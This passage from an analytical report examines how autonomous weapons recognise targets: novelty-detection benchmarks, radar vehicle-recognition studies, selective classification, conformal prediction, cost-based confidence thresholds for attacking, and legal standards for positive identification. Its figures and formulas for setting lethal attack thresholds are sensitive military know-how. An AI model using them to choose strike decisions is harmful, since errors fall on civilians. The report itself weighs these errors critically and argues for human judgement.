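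The second measure is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. Testers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. A false positive here is an unfamiliar object accepted as familiar. It becomes a false identification only if the recogniser then labels it a target.

In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 22 methods on pictures from an industrial sorting machine. They trained networks to recognise types of almond, wheat, seed or other food. The near novelties were other foods, the far ones were objects such as glass and stones, and the most distant were unrelated photographs. The table gives the average results for the methods described above and for GRAM, which checks patterns in the network's intermediate layers and performed best.

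| Method | FPR95, near | FPR95, far | FPR95, unrelated photographs | AUROC, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 69% | 61% | 57% | 80% |
| Energy | 60% | 49% | 56% | 78% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 37% | 20% | 82% |
| Nearest neighbour | 44% | 34% | 19% | 84% |
| OpenMax | 44% | 36% | 20% | 87% |
| GRAM | 36% | 20% | 0% | 88% |

The networks classified familiar foods with 93–96% accuracy and were well calibrated on them, with an expected calibration error below 5 percentage points, but they still accepted unfamiliar objects. Some of these errors are hard to explain by resemblance. In the almond task, GRAM accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. When Krumpl and colleagues set the threshold to accept 99% of familiar images, GRAM accepted 55% of near novelties and maximum softmax accepted 88%.

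In the earlier example of an area with 1,000 vehicles, the recogniser flagged 19 launchers and 10 civilian vehicles. Suppose all 10 civilian vehicles are farm machines of types missing from the training data. A novelty detector with an FPR95 of 69% would accept about seven of them and reject one of the 19 launchers. Of the 25 vehicles still flagged, 18 would be launchers, or 72%, compared with 66% before. With an FPR95 of 36%, about four farm machines would remain, and 82% of the flagged vehicles would be launchers.

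Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the ten machines are typical of unfamiliar objects, when they are the ones the recogniser has already given a high launcher score. A detector based on maximum softmax uses the same scores, so it would probably reject none of them.

Results on ordinary photographs are no more reassuring. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, report that on a set of 200 classes, maximum softmax had an FPR95 of 55% for near novelties and 35% for far ones. Their method, an improved outlier exposure, reduced these only to 51% and 33%.

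On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, far novelties were sometimes harder to detect than near ones. Standard outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 31% for near novelties and 55% for far ones. The outlier images used in training came from the same collection as one of the near test sets, though from different classes, which may explain much of the difference. The ranking of methods also changes with the kind of image, so a developer can't choose a method for a weapon from its results on another kind. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of only 59% for the Mahalanobis distance on near novelties with CIFAR-100, against 80% for maximum softmax. On the sorting-machine images, the Mahalanobis distance did better than maximum softmax.

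All these tests give the network an image containing one object. A detector that searches a whole scene can also miss the object entirely. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found that object detectors overlooked most unknown objects, especially those least like the training classes. Unknown objects that resembled the training classes were easier to locate, but the detectors more often assigned them to a known class and reported only about 14% of them as unknown. If a detector overlooks a tractor, the weapon will not target it, but the detector also will not alert anyone that the tractor is beside a target.

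New conditions can instead make the detector reject objects it should accept. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEarthSensing*, trained networks on satellite photographs of 94 categories and then tested novelty detectors on other overhead images. Average performance fell by about 20–30% when the angle, height, resolution or time changed, and by about 30–40% when the type of sensor changed. The detectors often flagged familiar categories as new.

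### Tests on radar images of military vehicles

For decades, researchers have tested radar recognisers on MSTAR, an American data set from the 1990s with 14,557 images of ten types of vehicle. Zhou and colleagues report that recent methods are close to the maximum possible accuracy on it, but warn that its few vehicle types, simple scenes and narrow range of imaging conditions may not reflect real operations. In the standard test, developers train a recogniser on images taken at an elevation of 17 degrees and test it at 15 degrees. A high score shows that the recogniser can tell the ten types apart in almost the same conditions as training. A newer data set, ATRNet-STAR, has 194,324 images of 40 types.

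MSTAR is still useful for experiments in which researchers withhold some vehicle types from training. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, Inkawhich (2023) trained recognisers on seven randomly chosen types and treated the other three as unknown. The recognisers started from a network trained on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, mostly of ships, and were then trained on up to 25 labelled images of each vehicle type. Inkawhich used a maximum softmax detector and averaged the results over 250 runs. The table shows the detector's AUROC with 25 labelled images per type.

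| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The three hidden vehicle types | 82% | 84% |
| Simulated vehicles on three backgrounds | 53–68% | 87–97% |
| Handwritten digits | 22% | 96% |
| Random noise | 21% | 99.5% |

With outlier exposure, the detector almost always separated noise from vehicles but was much worse at detecting hidden vehicle types. With ordinary training, it did worse on noise than on hidden vehicle types. Its AUROC of 21% on noise means that random noise received a higher score than a familiar vehicle in about four out of five comparisons. Inkawhich called this surprising and left the explanation to later work.

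In the same study, known vehicles viewed from a new angle of 30 degrees received scores similar to those of unknown vehicles. A threshold strict enough to reject the unknown vehicles would also have rejected most of the known ones viewed at that angle.

Forces often lack real radar images of enemy vehicles, so developers train recognisers on simulated ones. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks on simulated images of ten MSTAR vehicle types and tested them on real images of the same types. At first, the networks classified only 11–26% of the real images correctly. Adding heavy random noise to the simulated images during training raised this to 73–92%. The researchers chose the noise level by checking results on those same real images, which a force would not have for a vehicle it had only simulated.

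They then applied the nearest-neighbour detector to four of the networks. The ranges in the table cover those four.

| Test images | Flagged as out-of-distribution | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with added noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |
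| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No correct class |
| Random noise | 100% | No correct class |

The detector flagged every photograph and every noise image, but also many clean simulated images that the networks classified almost perfectly. Among real images from a similar angle, the networks mislabelled 8–24% of those the detector did not flag and 22–48% of those it did, depending on the network, so the flags gave some indication of error. At 30 degrees, however, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, though that test had only 114 images of two vehicle types. The researchers concluded that the flags were not a good substitute for measuring accuracy.

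Awais and colleagues removed one class of ship at a time from training and measured whether detectors could tell it from the other two. The results depended heavily on which class was missing. For tankers, the best AUROC from distance to the class means was 88% on the sharper set of images and 48% on the coarser one, which is no better than guessing. Each figure is the best of six models, so a developer who had to pick a model in advance could do worse.

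### What a novelty detector can guarantee

Engineers can control how many familiar images a novelty detector rejects only while conditions stay the same. Rainey and colleagues set their threshold to reject 1% of the reference images. It rejected 1–2% of new images of the same kind, but up to 32% of real images from a similar angle.

No setting controls how many unfamiliar objects the system accepts as targets, because that depends on which objects it encounters. Testers can measure the error rate for farm machines, buses and cranes if they have pictures of them, but the results don't put an upper limit on the rate for a vehicle they did not think to test.

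Most of the evidence suggests that detectors catch inputs very unlike the training data better than they catch look-alikes. This was true for the sorting-machine images, the larger set of photographs and radar recognisers trained with outlier exposure. It was not true for CIFAR-100 or for radar recognisers with ordinary training, so developers have to test detectors even on random noise. A force that has done this testing can reasonably use a detector to screen out sensor faults and scenes unlike any in the training data.

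Passing the out-of-distribution detector is weak evidence that a vehicle is not a civilian look-alike. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* concludes that existing benchmarks do not give sufficient safety guarantees where known and unknown objects may have many features in common. Launchers built on commercial lorry chassis share many features with civilian lorries. If developers anticipate a particular look-alike, they can collect images of it, add it to the recogniser's list as a civilian class and measure how often the recogniser still misclassifies it as a launcher.

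## When the system should decline to identify

A system may withhold a label because its novelty detector flags an object as unfamiliar, or because a vehicle of a familiar kind gets similar scores for two classes, such as 0.55 for launcher and 0.45 for lorry. Engineers call withholding a label abstention. It resembles the legal rule on doubt but has different consequences.

Doubt about whether a person is a civilian rules out an attack on him, but a system's abstention only leaves a label blank. Designers have to decide whether a blank label sends the image to a person, makes the weapon circle back for another look, or has no effect on an attack already under way. A soldier in doubt must also look again if that is feasible, whereas software does so only if it is programmed to. A recogniser with a simple threshold abstains only when its score is low, so it would still label the lorry carrying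 steel pipes, which scores high.

### Coverage and selective risk

A recogniser combined with a rule for refusing is called a selective classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measure it with two numbers. Coverage is the share of objects on which the system gives an answer. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

selective risk = wrong answers / all answers given

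Under the simplest rule, the system declines to identify any image whose highest softmax score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage at many thresholds gives a risk-coverage curve. The table shows points on the curve for a network that Geifman and El-Yaniv trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

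| Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 6.5% |
| 98% | 5.7% |
| 93% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 85% | 1.5% |
| 79% | 0.9% |

The curve rises slowly until coverage reaches about 85%, then faster as the network starts classifying harder images.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with the best one possible. If a network classifies 93.5% of images correctly, a perfect ranking would put all of those first, and there would be no errors until coverage passed 93.5%. The CIFAR-10 network had a selective risk of 3.8% at almost that coverage, because some of its wrong answers scored higher than some of its right ones. Temperature scaling does little to fix this, because it rarely changes the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot found that combining several networks, or using more of the information in a network's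 features, helps more. No method can remove the part of the gap that comes from truly ambiguous images, such as two identical lorries under tarpaulins.

Selective risk counts every kind of error equally, which can mislead an attacker. Suppose a system labels 900 of 1,000 vehicles and gets nine wrong, a selective risk of 1%. If all nine are lorries labelled as launchers, and the system correctly labels 18 real launchers, a third of its launcher labels are false.

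Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish a limit on the expected harm averaged over every object the system processes from a limit on the average harm per accepted object. In the earlier example, the recogniser flagged 29 of 1,000 vehicles as launchers, and 10 of those were civilian. Those 10 were 1% of all vehicles but 34% of the flagged ones, so the recogniser would meet a 5% limit of the first kind and badly fail one of the second. The second kind of limit is closer to positive identification (PID), which concerns the vehicle about to be attacked.

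Testers also need enough data to show that a limit on the error rate holds. Geifman and El-Yaniv calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced the few errors seen in a test. If a single threshold is fixed in advance and the test produces no errors, that rate b solves (1 − b)^m = 0.001, where m is the number of accepted images and 0.001 is the tolerated chance of being wrong about the limit. To show that fewer than 1% of launcher labels are false, testers would need 688 independent launcher labels, all correct. Hundreds of pictures of the same five launchers would not count because they are not independent.

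### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each object a set of possible classes instead of a single label. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, set out the standard recipe, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Developers hold back some labelled images from training, say n = 99.
2. For each one they compute a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the score the recogniser gave to the correct class. A launcher that scored 0.90 as a launcher gets 0.10, and one that scored 0.05 gets 0.95.
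3. They choose a tolerated miss rate α, say 0.05, and sort the nonconformity scores from low to high. They take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is the 95th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new vehicle, the system lists every class with a nonconformity score of 0.85 or less, meaning a recogniser score of at least 0.15.

A vehicle that scores 0.80 for launcher, 0.17 for lorry and 0.03 for tank gets the set {launcher, lorry}. Since the set includes a civilian vehicle, the system has made no identification, even though launcher scored 0.80. A vehicle that scores 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 gets {launcher} alone. A stricter cut-off can leave the set empty, which should also count as a refusal.

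If the new vehicle comes from the same mix as the 99 held-back ones, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls in the first 95, so that the set includes the true class, is therefore at least 95%. This guarantee depends on the data being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new examples would make no difference. It holds even for a poor recogniser, which produces larger sets.

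Researchers also use "coverage" to mean the share of sets that contain the true class. In this report, that share is called "set coverage" to distinguish it from the share of objects a system decides.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even with 95% set coverage, far fewer than 95% of the vehicles marked {launcher} may be launchers. Among 1,000 vehicles, this coverage permits 50 sets that omit the true class, and all 50 could belong to lorries marked {launcher}. If the area held 20 launchers and the system marked them all correctly, 50 of its 70 launcher identifications would be false, and the coverage guarantee would still hold.

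An attacker, however, acts on only some of the sets. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) point out in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that choosing which objects to accept breaks the exchangeability on which the guarantee depends. Their method first sets an acceptance threshold using the held-back images and the new one together, treating them all alike. It then computes a second threshold from the accepted images only. The resulting limit applies to accepted objects, but a 1% limit needs about 99 accepted examples. The exact version repeats the calculation for every new object. Another version reuses the same thresholds, so it needs less computation and would suit a weapon with little computing power. In tests, it was only slightly more cautious than the exact version.

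Averaging over classes can also hide a dangerous failure on one class. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 vehicles are ambulances, and the sets omit "ambulance" for all of them. If the sets also miss 30 other vehicles, overall set coverage is still 95%, but coverage for ambulances is zero.

Class-conditional conformal prediction addresses this by computing a separate cut-off for each class. With α at 0.05, the sets for at least 95% of ambulances will include "ambulance", so the system can mark at most 5% of ambulances as {launcher}. This direct limit on false identifications is the most useful thing conformal prediction offers an attacker. The limit has to be low, though, because there are usually many civilian vehicles. With 980 of them, a 5% limit permits 49 false identifications, a 1% limit about ten and a 0.1% limit about one.

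Tight limits need many examples. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the minimum for a class as 1/α − 1, which is 19 examples for a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer ambulance examples than the minimum, the cut-off becomes infinite and "ambulance" goes into every set, so the system would never mark anything as {launcher}. This is inconvenient, but it avoids marking an ambulance as {launcher}. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) addresses the shortage by pooling classes with similar scores. But if a developer pools ambulances with delivery vans, the guarantee covers the pool as a whole, and it holds for ambulances only if their scores are distributed like those of vans.

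All of these guarantees depend on the vehicles in the area resembling the held-back ones. Sharma and Dutta tested a mismatch by computing cut-offs on photographs in 1,000 classes and applying them to sketches of the same classes, aiming for a set coverage of 90%. The table gives results for one of the models, CLIP, which matches images to written class names.

| Method | Labelled sketches needed | Set coverage | Set coverage for the worst class | Average classes per set |
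|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, from photographs | None | 86% | 0% | 27 |
| A cut-off per class, from photographs | None | 87% | 0% | 45 |
| A cut-off per class, from sketches | Some for every class | 91% | 75% | 39 |
| One cut-off, refusing sets of more than five classes | None | 88% of the 47% accepted | Not measured | 2 |

With the single cut-off, average coverage fell by only four points, but 10–12% of classes had coverage below 70% in each of the three model families tested. Chance alone would have put almost no classes below that level. Raising the coverage target from 90% to 99.9% brought CLIP's worst class up to only 31%, with sets that listed 453 classes on average. A class's accuracy and confidence on photographs did little to predict how well the system would handle it on sketches. Sketches of household objects differ greatly from radar images of vehicles, but a force that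 calibrates on one country's ambulances and fights in another faces the same kind of problem. It would need labelled pictures of local ambulances to find out whether coverage held for them.

A guarantee that holds under any change in conditions must either rest on further assumptions or let the system abstain on some inputs, according to *Learning When to Stop* (2026). One algorithm it describes, Rejectron, looks for classifiers that agree on the training data but disagree on the new data, and abstains where they disagree. A related approach can reject the new data as a whole. The military equivalent would be to switch off automatic identification for an entire district because its traffic looks too different from the traffic the system was tested on.

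### Applications to military images

Conformal risk control extends the method from omitted classes to other kinds of error. Developers choose a measure of loss that shrinks as the system reports more, then pick the setting that keeps the expected loss below α. *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024) applies it to satellite images and to drone pictures of objects floating at sea. The researchers, working for Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, limited the share of real objects the detector missed, because a miss is generally the most serious error in intelligence work, though they also worried that false alarms would frustrate analysts. They tried loose limits of 30–50% for the satellite images and 10–30% for the drone pictures. Some real objects had scores close to zero, so a strict limit on misses would have let through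 many false alarms.

For a weapon, an attacker needs a limit on false identifications rather than on misses, because developers meet a limit on misses by lowering the confidence threshold, which makes false identifications more likely.

More recent work on target recognition has focused on rejecting unknown vehicles. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, trained groups of 25 networks on simulated radar images, usually with a few real ones added. Ten vehicle types were targets. Three others were known "confusers", which the networks learned to reject, and the remaining types appeared only in the test. The system rejects a vehicle if the average size of its feature vector across the networks is too small.

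Their refusal threshold is the one with the largest gap between the share of confusers rejected and the share of targets wrongly rejected, which weighs the two errors equally. If one threshold rejects 90% of confusers and 10% of targets, and another rejects 99% and 25%, the rule picks the first, with a gap of 80 points against 74, although it accepts ten times as many confusers. This may be reasonable for comparing networks in a laboratory. A force that used the rule for a weapon would be treating a missed target and a wrongly accepted civilian lorry as equally bad, probably without having decided to. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) instead attaches a score to each answer to help users decide whether to rely on it, but they must still choose the cut-off.

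### What happens after a refusal

A refusal protects people only if something safe follows it, and that depends on the equipment.

When software that helps an image analyst declines to identify an object, the object goes into a queue and nobody attacks it in the meantime. This default is safe for anyone near the object, but it takes time. If the software declines to identify 2,000 objects in a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the queue holds almost 17 hours of work. A launcher near the end of the queue may have moved by the time the analyst reaches it, and waiting is less safe for the people it is about to fire at.

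If a gunner's sight shows no box around a vehicle the system declined to identify, the gunner may assume that nothing is there. If it shows a box without a class, he may take the box as a sign of a target. The better default is probably a marker labelled "unidentified" that looks different from a target cue, leaving the gunner to identify the vehicle by other means. Holding fire in the meantime protects a civilian driver, but it doesn't protect the crew if the vehicle is about to shoot. Ship defences have the same problem with even less time. Sari describes the Phalanx gun as going from search to engagement without operator input. If it declines to classify a fast object coming towards the ship, holding fire may lead to the loss of the ship, and firing may bring down a passenger aircraft. No default is safe for everyone, which is a reason to keep civilian aircraft away from such systems and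 to have a person supervise them, as the ICRC reports that forces often do.

A loitering munition can circle and look again from another angle, so it has a safe default until its fuel runs low. Planners must decide beforehand where it goes then, such as back to a landing site or into empty ground.

Each additional look at an object gives the system another chance to misidentify it. Suppose a civilian lorry has a 1% chance of passing the threshold on any one look, and the weapon attacks the first time this happens. If the looks were independent, the chance of an attack within 50 looks would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Real looks at the same lorry are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but tests on single images would not measure it. Developers should test whole flights, and the weapon should combine the evidence from all its looks rather than attack as soon as one image passes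 the threshold.

A missile in its last seconds has no time to delay a decision, so a refusal is safe only if the missile can still steer to a place without people that somebody has chosen in advance. A missile that can accelerate sideways at 5 g could shift its point of impact by nearly 100 metres with two seconds left, but by only about 6 metres with half a second left. Disarming the warhead would reduce the harm, though the missile would still hit something at high speed. The camera gets its clearest view of the target at the end of the flight, when there is least time to act on it. Designers therefore need to establish the last moment at which a refusal can change the outcome, and require a sufficient identification before then. The ICRC (2022) has called for rules that ensure timely intervention and deactivation, which neither a person nor the software can provide after that moment.

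### Whether frequent refusals make a system useless

A system that declined to identify anything would meet any limit on errors without being useful. Critics of abstention can object that a system which declines to identify even half of what it sees is not worth taking into battle. Crews who keep seeing "unidentified" may switch it off, or press for a lower threshold until it gives them answers. Bai and Jin accept part of this objection, noting that abstaining too often limits what a model can do.

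In the CIFAR-10 results, lowering the threshold to raise coverage from 79% to 98% meant the network answered on 19 more images in every 100 and got about five of them wrong. The error rate across all answers was still only 5.7%, but among the extra answers it was about 25%. A crew that lowers the threshold mostly adds the objects the recogniser is worst at, and the overall error rate understates how often it gets them wrong.

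Frequent refusals are also a sign that the recogniser doesn't suit the place, the sensor or the task. Adding a second sensor, training on pictures of local vehicles or narrowing the list of targets might reduce refusals without increasing errors. These changes take too long to help a crew already under fire, so the force should decide beforehand who may change the threshold and under what conditions. Setting or changing the threshold involves deciding how much weight to give a refusal.

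A requirement can also state a minimum coverage alongside a maximum error rate, so that developers can't satisfy one by sacrificing the other. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides a statistical method that simultaneously bounds the error rate among accepted outputs, the acceptance rate and the system's overall usefulness. If no threshold meets both limits, the force should not use the recogniser to select targets for attack, though it may still be good enough to sort images for analysts.

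## How to set the confidence threshold for an attack

None of the official texts gives a numerical threshold for a weapon that attacks when a probability is high enough. Engineers in other fields derive thresholds from how serious each kind of error is, and a force can do the same for attacks. The calculation shows how much weight a chosen threshold gives to harming the people who may be in the vehicle. But if a force relies on the calculation alone, the resulting threshold can be low enough to allow firing at something that is probably civilian.

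### Attacking or holding fire

Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a lawful target. This must be a calibrated probability, corrected for the base rate in the area, and not a raw score. Let C_wrong be the harm of attacking a civilian vehicle and C_missed the harm of sparing a real target. Then:

expected harm of attacking = (1 − p) × C_wrong

expected harm of holding fire = p × C_missed

Attacking does less harm on average if (1 − p) × C_wrong is smaller than p × C_missed, which rearranges to:

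p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters.

| Harm of a wrong attack compared with a missed target | Threshold | Chance of error at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 1 in 10 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula, instead of a customary cut-off of 0.5, to decide which cybersecurity alerts deserve attention. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether to allocate a donated kidney in the normal order or depart from that order. Across the seven cost ratios the paper tests, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.10.

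The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much worse a wrong attack is taken to be than a missed target. A force that picks 0.90 because it is a round number has in effect decided that a wrong attack is nine times as bad. An investigator can then ask whether anyone in the force believed this when the threshold was set.

C_wrong has to include harm to bystanders. If the vehicle turns out to be a crane lorry, destroying it brings no military advantage, and every death nearby counts as harm from the mistake.

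Using a single threshold also means treating all mistakes as equally bad. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots that follow instructions, uses a table of losses instead. The operator enters a loss for each combination of an action (execute, ask or refuse) and a condition (the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe), and the robot takes the action with the lowest expected loss. A similar table for attacks might assign a loss of 1 to hitting a decoy, 99 to hitting a civilian lorry and 1 to sparing a launcher. Suppose two vehicles each have a 0.97 probability of being a launcher, but the first might otherwise be a decoy and the second a civilian lorry. Holding fire has an expected loss of 0.97 for either vehicle, while attacking has an expected loss of 0.03 for the first and 2.97 for the second. Minimising expected loss therefore means attacking only the first, whereas a threshold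 on the launcher probability would give the same decision for both.

### Looking again

Besides firing or holding fire, an attacker can often wait, move the camera or ask for another sensor. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the mathematics of this choice to C. K. Chow in 1957. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the simplest version of Chow's rule, which assigns a loss of 1 to either kind of error and a loss of c to declining to answer. The system then answers only if p, the probability that the positive answer is correct, is above 1 − c or below c. With c at 0.2, it gives a positive answer only if p is above 0.8.

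The errors in an attack decision are not equally serious. Suppose a wrong attack carries a loss of 99, a missed target a loss of 1, and a second look, which always identifies the object correctly, a loss of 0.2.

| Probability of a lawful target | Cost of attacking | Cost of holding fire | Cost of looking again | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 89.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Hold fire |
| 0.50 | 49.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Look again |
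| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Look again |
| 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.20 | Look again |
| 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.20 | Attack |

Attacking has a lower expected loss than taking a second look only when 99 × (1 − p) is below 0.2, which means p must be above about 0.998. The option of a second look therefore lowers the acceptable chance of error from one in 100 to about one in 500.

Real second looks are less dependable. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026), which chooses thresholds for robots in a similar way, warns that its calculation assumes a fixed cost for deferring and ignores the possibility that the next step fails. If the second look settled the matter only half the time and otherwise revealed nothing, the threshold in the attack example would be about 0.996. If looking cost 0.99 or more, perhaps because the launcher was about to fire, a second look would never be worthwhile and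 the threshold would return to 0.99.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls this impossible in practice and adds that the costs are usually unknown too. One alternative it describes minimises the cost of errors while keeping refusals below a set rate. A cap on refusals would be dangerous for a weapon, because in a district full of unfamiliar lorries the system would have to label vehicles it should have declined to identify.

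Developers who distrust their model's probabilities can instead try each threshold on labelled test images and choose the one with the lowest total penalty for errors and refusals, as *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* recommends. On the CIFAR-10 results described earlier, answering every image gives the lowest penalty of the listed settings if an error counts twice as much as a refusal. The best setting is 85% coverage if an error counts five times as much, and 79% if it counts 20 times as much. The result holds only for objects like those in the test. A threshold based on these penalties also handles only what Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call ambiguity rejection, so the novelty detector has to remain a separate check.

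### The legal duty to keep checking

The law may require a second look even when attacking is the best choice under Chow's rule. Schmitt and Schauss hold that an attacker who is already certain enough to treat the target as lawful must still use feasible means to resolve any remaining doubt that is more than speculative.

They also offer a formula for when a precaution is not feasible. Staff multiply each military disadvantage of taking the precaution by its probability, and do the same for each civilian harm. The precaution is infeasible if the military total is excessive in relation to the civilian total, meaning that there is a significant imbalance between them. Chow's rule has no such margin, because it recommends attacking as soon as the disadvantages of waiting slightly outweigh the benefits.

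When confidence in the vehicle's identification is 0.999, the military loss from looking again is 0.2, about twice the expected civilian harm of 0.1, so the force should attack under Chow's rule. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a military loss twice the expected civilian harm is not excessive, in which case the force would have to look again. If waiting meant losing the launcher altogether, the military loss would be ten times the expected civilian harm, and the case for firing would be much stronger.

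Risk to the attacker's own forces counts as a military disadvantage. Some writers hold that any increase in that risk makes a precaution infeasible, but Schmitt and Schauss reject this as extreme. The argument is weak in any case for an uncrewed weapon circling a parked vehicle, since waiting may use only fuel.

### How errors accumulate

A threshold sets the lowest probability at which the weapon may attack. The number of mistakes depends on the average probability of the targets it attacks. If a force makes 200 attacks at an average probability of 0.97, about six will be wrong (200 × 0.03). If the errors are independent, the chance of no mistakes is about one in 400.

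Two districts with the same threshold of 0.95 can have very different numbers of mistakes. Over 200 attacks, a district would expect about two mistakes if most targets are clear and the average confidence is 0.99, but about eight if most are barely above the threshold and the average is 0.96. The true number could be far from the estimate because errors tend to come in groups. For example, one common type of lorry that looks like a launcher could cause all of them.

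A commander might prefer to limit the average error rate, for example by allowing no more than 3% of attacks to be wrong. Such a limit can supplement a confidence threshold but cannot replace it, because positive identification (PID) applies to each target separately. Under an average limit alone, strong identifications could make up for weak ones. A force could attack 160 vehicles at 0.99 confidence and 40 at 0.89 and still average 0.97, but more than four of the six expected mistakes would come from the 40 weaker identifications.

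### Whether certainty should vary with the stakes

The cost-based rule lets the threshold fall as the target becomes more dangerous. Schmitt and Schauss accept this for the law. They compare the value of an attack with the harm of a misidentification:

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

V_DE is the value of the desired effect and P_DE the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the harm to civilians or civilian objects if the target has been misidentified, and P_UH is the probability of that harm. P_DE has three factors: the probability of correct identification, the probability that the attack kills or damages the target, and N, the strength of the link between that damage and the desired effect. P_UH is the probability of misidentification multiplied by the probability of damage.

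If the vehicle must be either a lawful target or civilian, and the weapon would destroy either equally well, the formula reduces to:

p > V_UH / (V_UH + N × V_DE)

When N is 1, this is the threshold based on the two harms alone. If a wrongful attack does 19 times as much harm as a missed target, reducing N to 0.5, perhaps because the enemy has spare launchers, raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.974.

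Schmitt and Schauss would object to programming this into a weapon. They warn against applying it mechanically, since nobody can express the value of an attack precisely, and they leave the decision to a reasonable commander. Their argument relies on an analogy with proportionality, under which the law already lets attackers accept more civilian harm for a greater military gain. The analogy is imperfect, because proportionality concerns harm incidental to an attack on a lawful target, while the law forbids making civilians the target whatever the gain. Some risk of error is unavoidable, so the acceptable risk can reasonably vary, but it does not follow that a large enough gain can justify any level of doubt.

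Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, argues in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (2012) that the standard for an attack should depend on the type of target. He starts from the premise that the law requires a commander's judgement to be reasonable, not correct. American courts require police to have more information before a greater intrusion, and Corn argues that commanders should likewise need more when the presumption that a target is civilian is stronger.

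| Proposed target | Standard | What the commander needs |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy troops or equipment, few civilians nearby | Reasonable suspicion | Some specific fact, read with military experience |
| Normally civilian property | Probable cause | A fair probability, not necessarily above one half |
| Apparent civilian in an area of active combat | Preponderance | More likely than not |
| Apparent civilian outside the conflict area | Clear and convincing evidence | No other rational conclusion |

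Corn rejects a uniform standard because armies sometimes shell places where they only predict the enemy will be, and he thinks requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would make such fire impossible. But his lower standards are hard to reconcile with PID. "More likely than not" corresponds to a harm ratio of 1 to 1, which treats killing a civilian as no worse than sparing a fighter. His scheme is also circular for a recogniser, because choosing the standard requires knowing whether the vehicle is a launcher (first row) or a civilian lorry (second row), which is what the recogniser has to determine.

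Haque (2012) rejects balancing altogether in *Killing in the Fog of War*. He argues that killing someone is morally worse than letting someone die, and that killing a civilian intentionally is worse than doing so unintentionally. Balancing leaves out both differences, so in some cases it would allow soldiers to kill people who are almost certainly civilians. Haque therefore requires, as a fixed minimum, that a soldier reasonably believe the person is a combatant. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on the harm that errors would cause, weighted for the difference between killing and letting die. Soldiers must either accept whatever risk is needed to reach that certainty or hold fire.

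Schmitt and Schauss report that Haque's later book adds two conditions to reasonable belief. The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are not, and it must be substantial enough to support any belief at all. A confidence score addresses at most the first condition, because it does not show how much evidence the score is based on.

In *Deontological Distinction in War*, the philosopher Kimberly Ferzan (2019) keeps a floor but replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, partly because she thinks that relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. She also argues that considering the difference between killing and letting die above the floor counts that difference twice. Corn mentions a stricter proposal, requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt for targeting, but prefers clear and convincing evidence even for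 strikes far from the fighting.

Others deny that the judgement can be expressed as a number. At the conference that drafted Protocol I, some delegates objected that proportionality compares values with no common measure, and the same objection applies to a harm ratio. A commander who accepts the objection can still decide without a figure, but a weapon that compares a probability with a threshold needs one. If those deploying the weapon refuse to choose the number, they leave the choice to whoever wrote the default setting. So if the objection is right, the software should only point out candidates for a person to judge.

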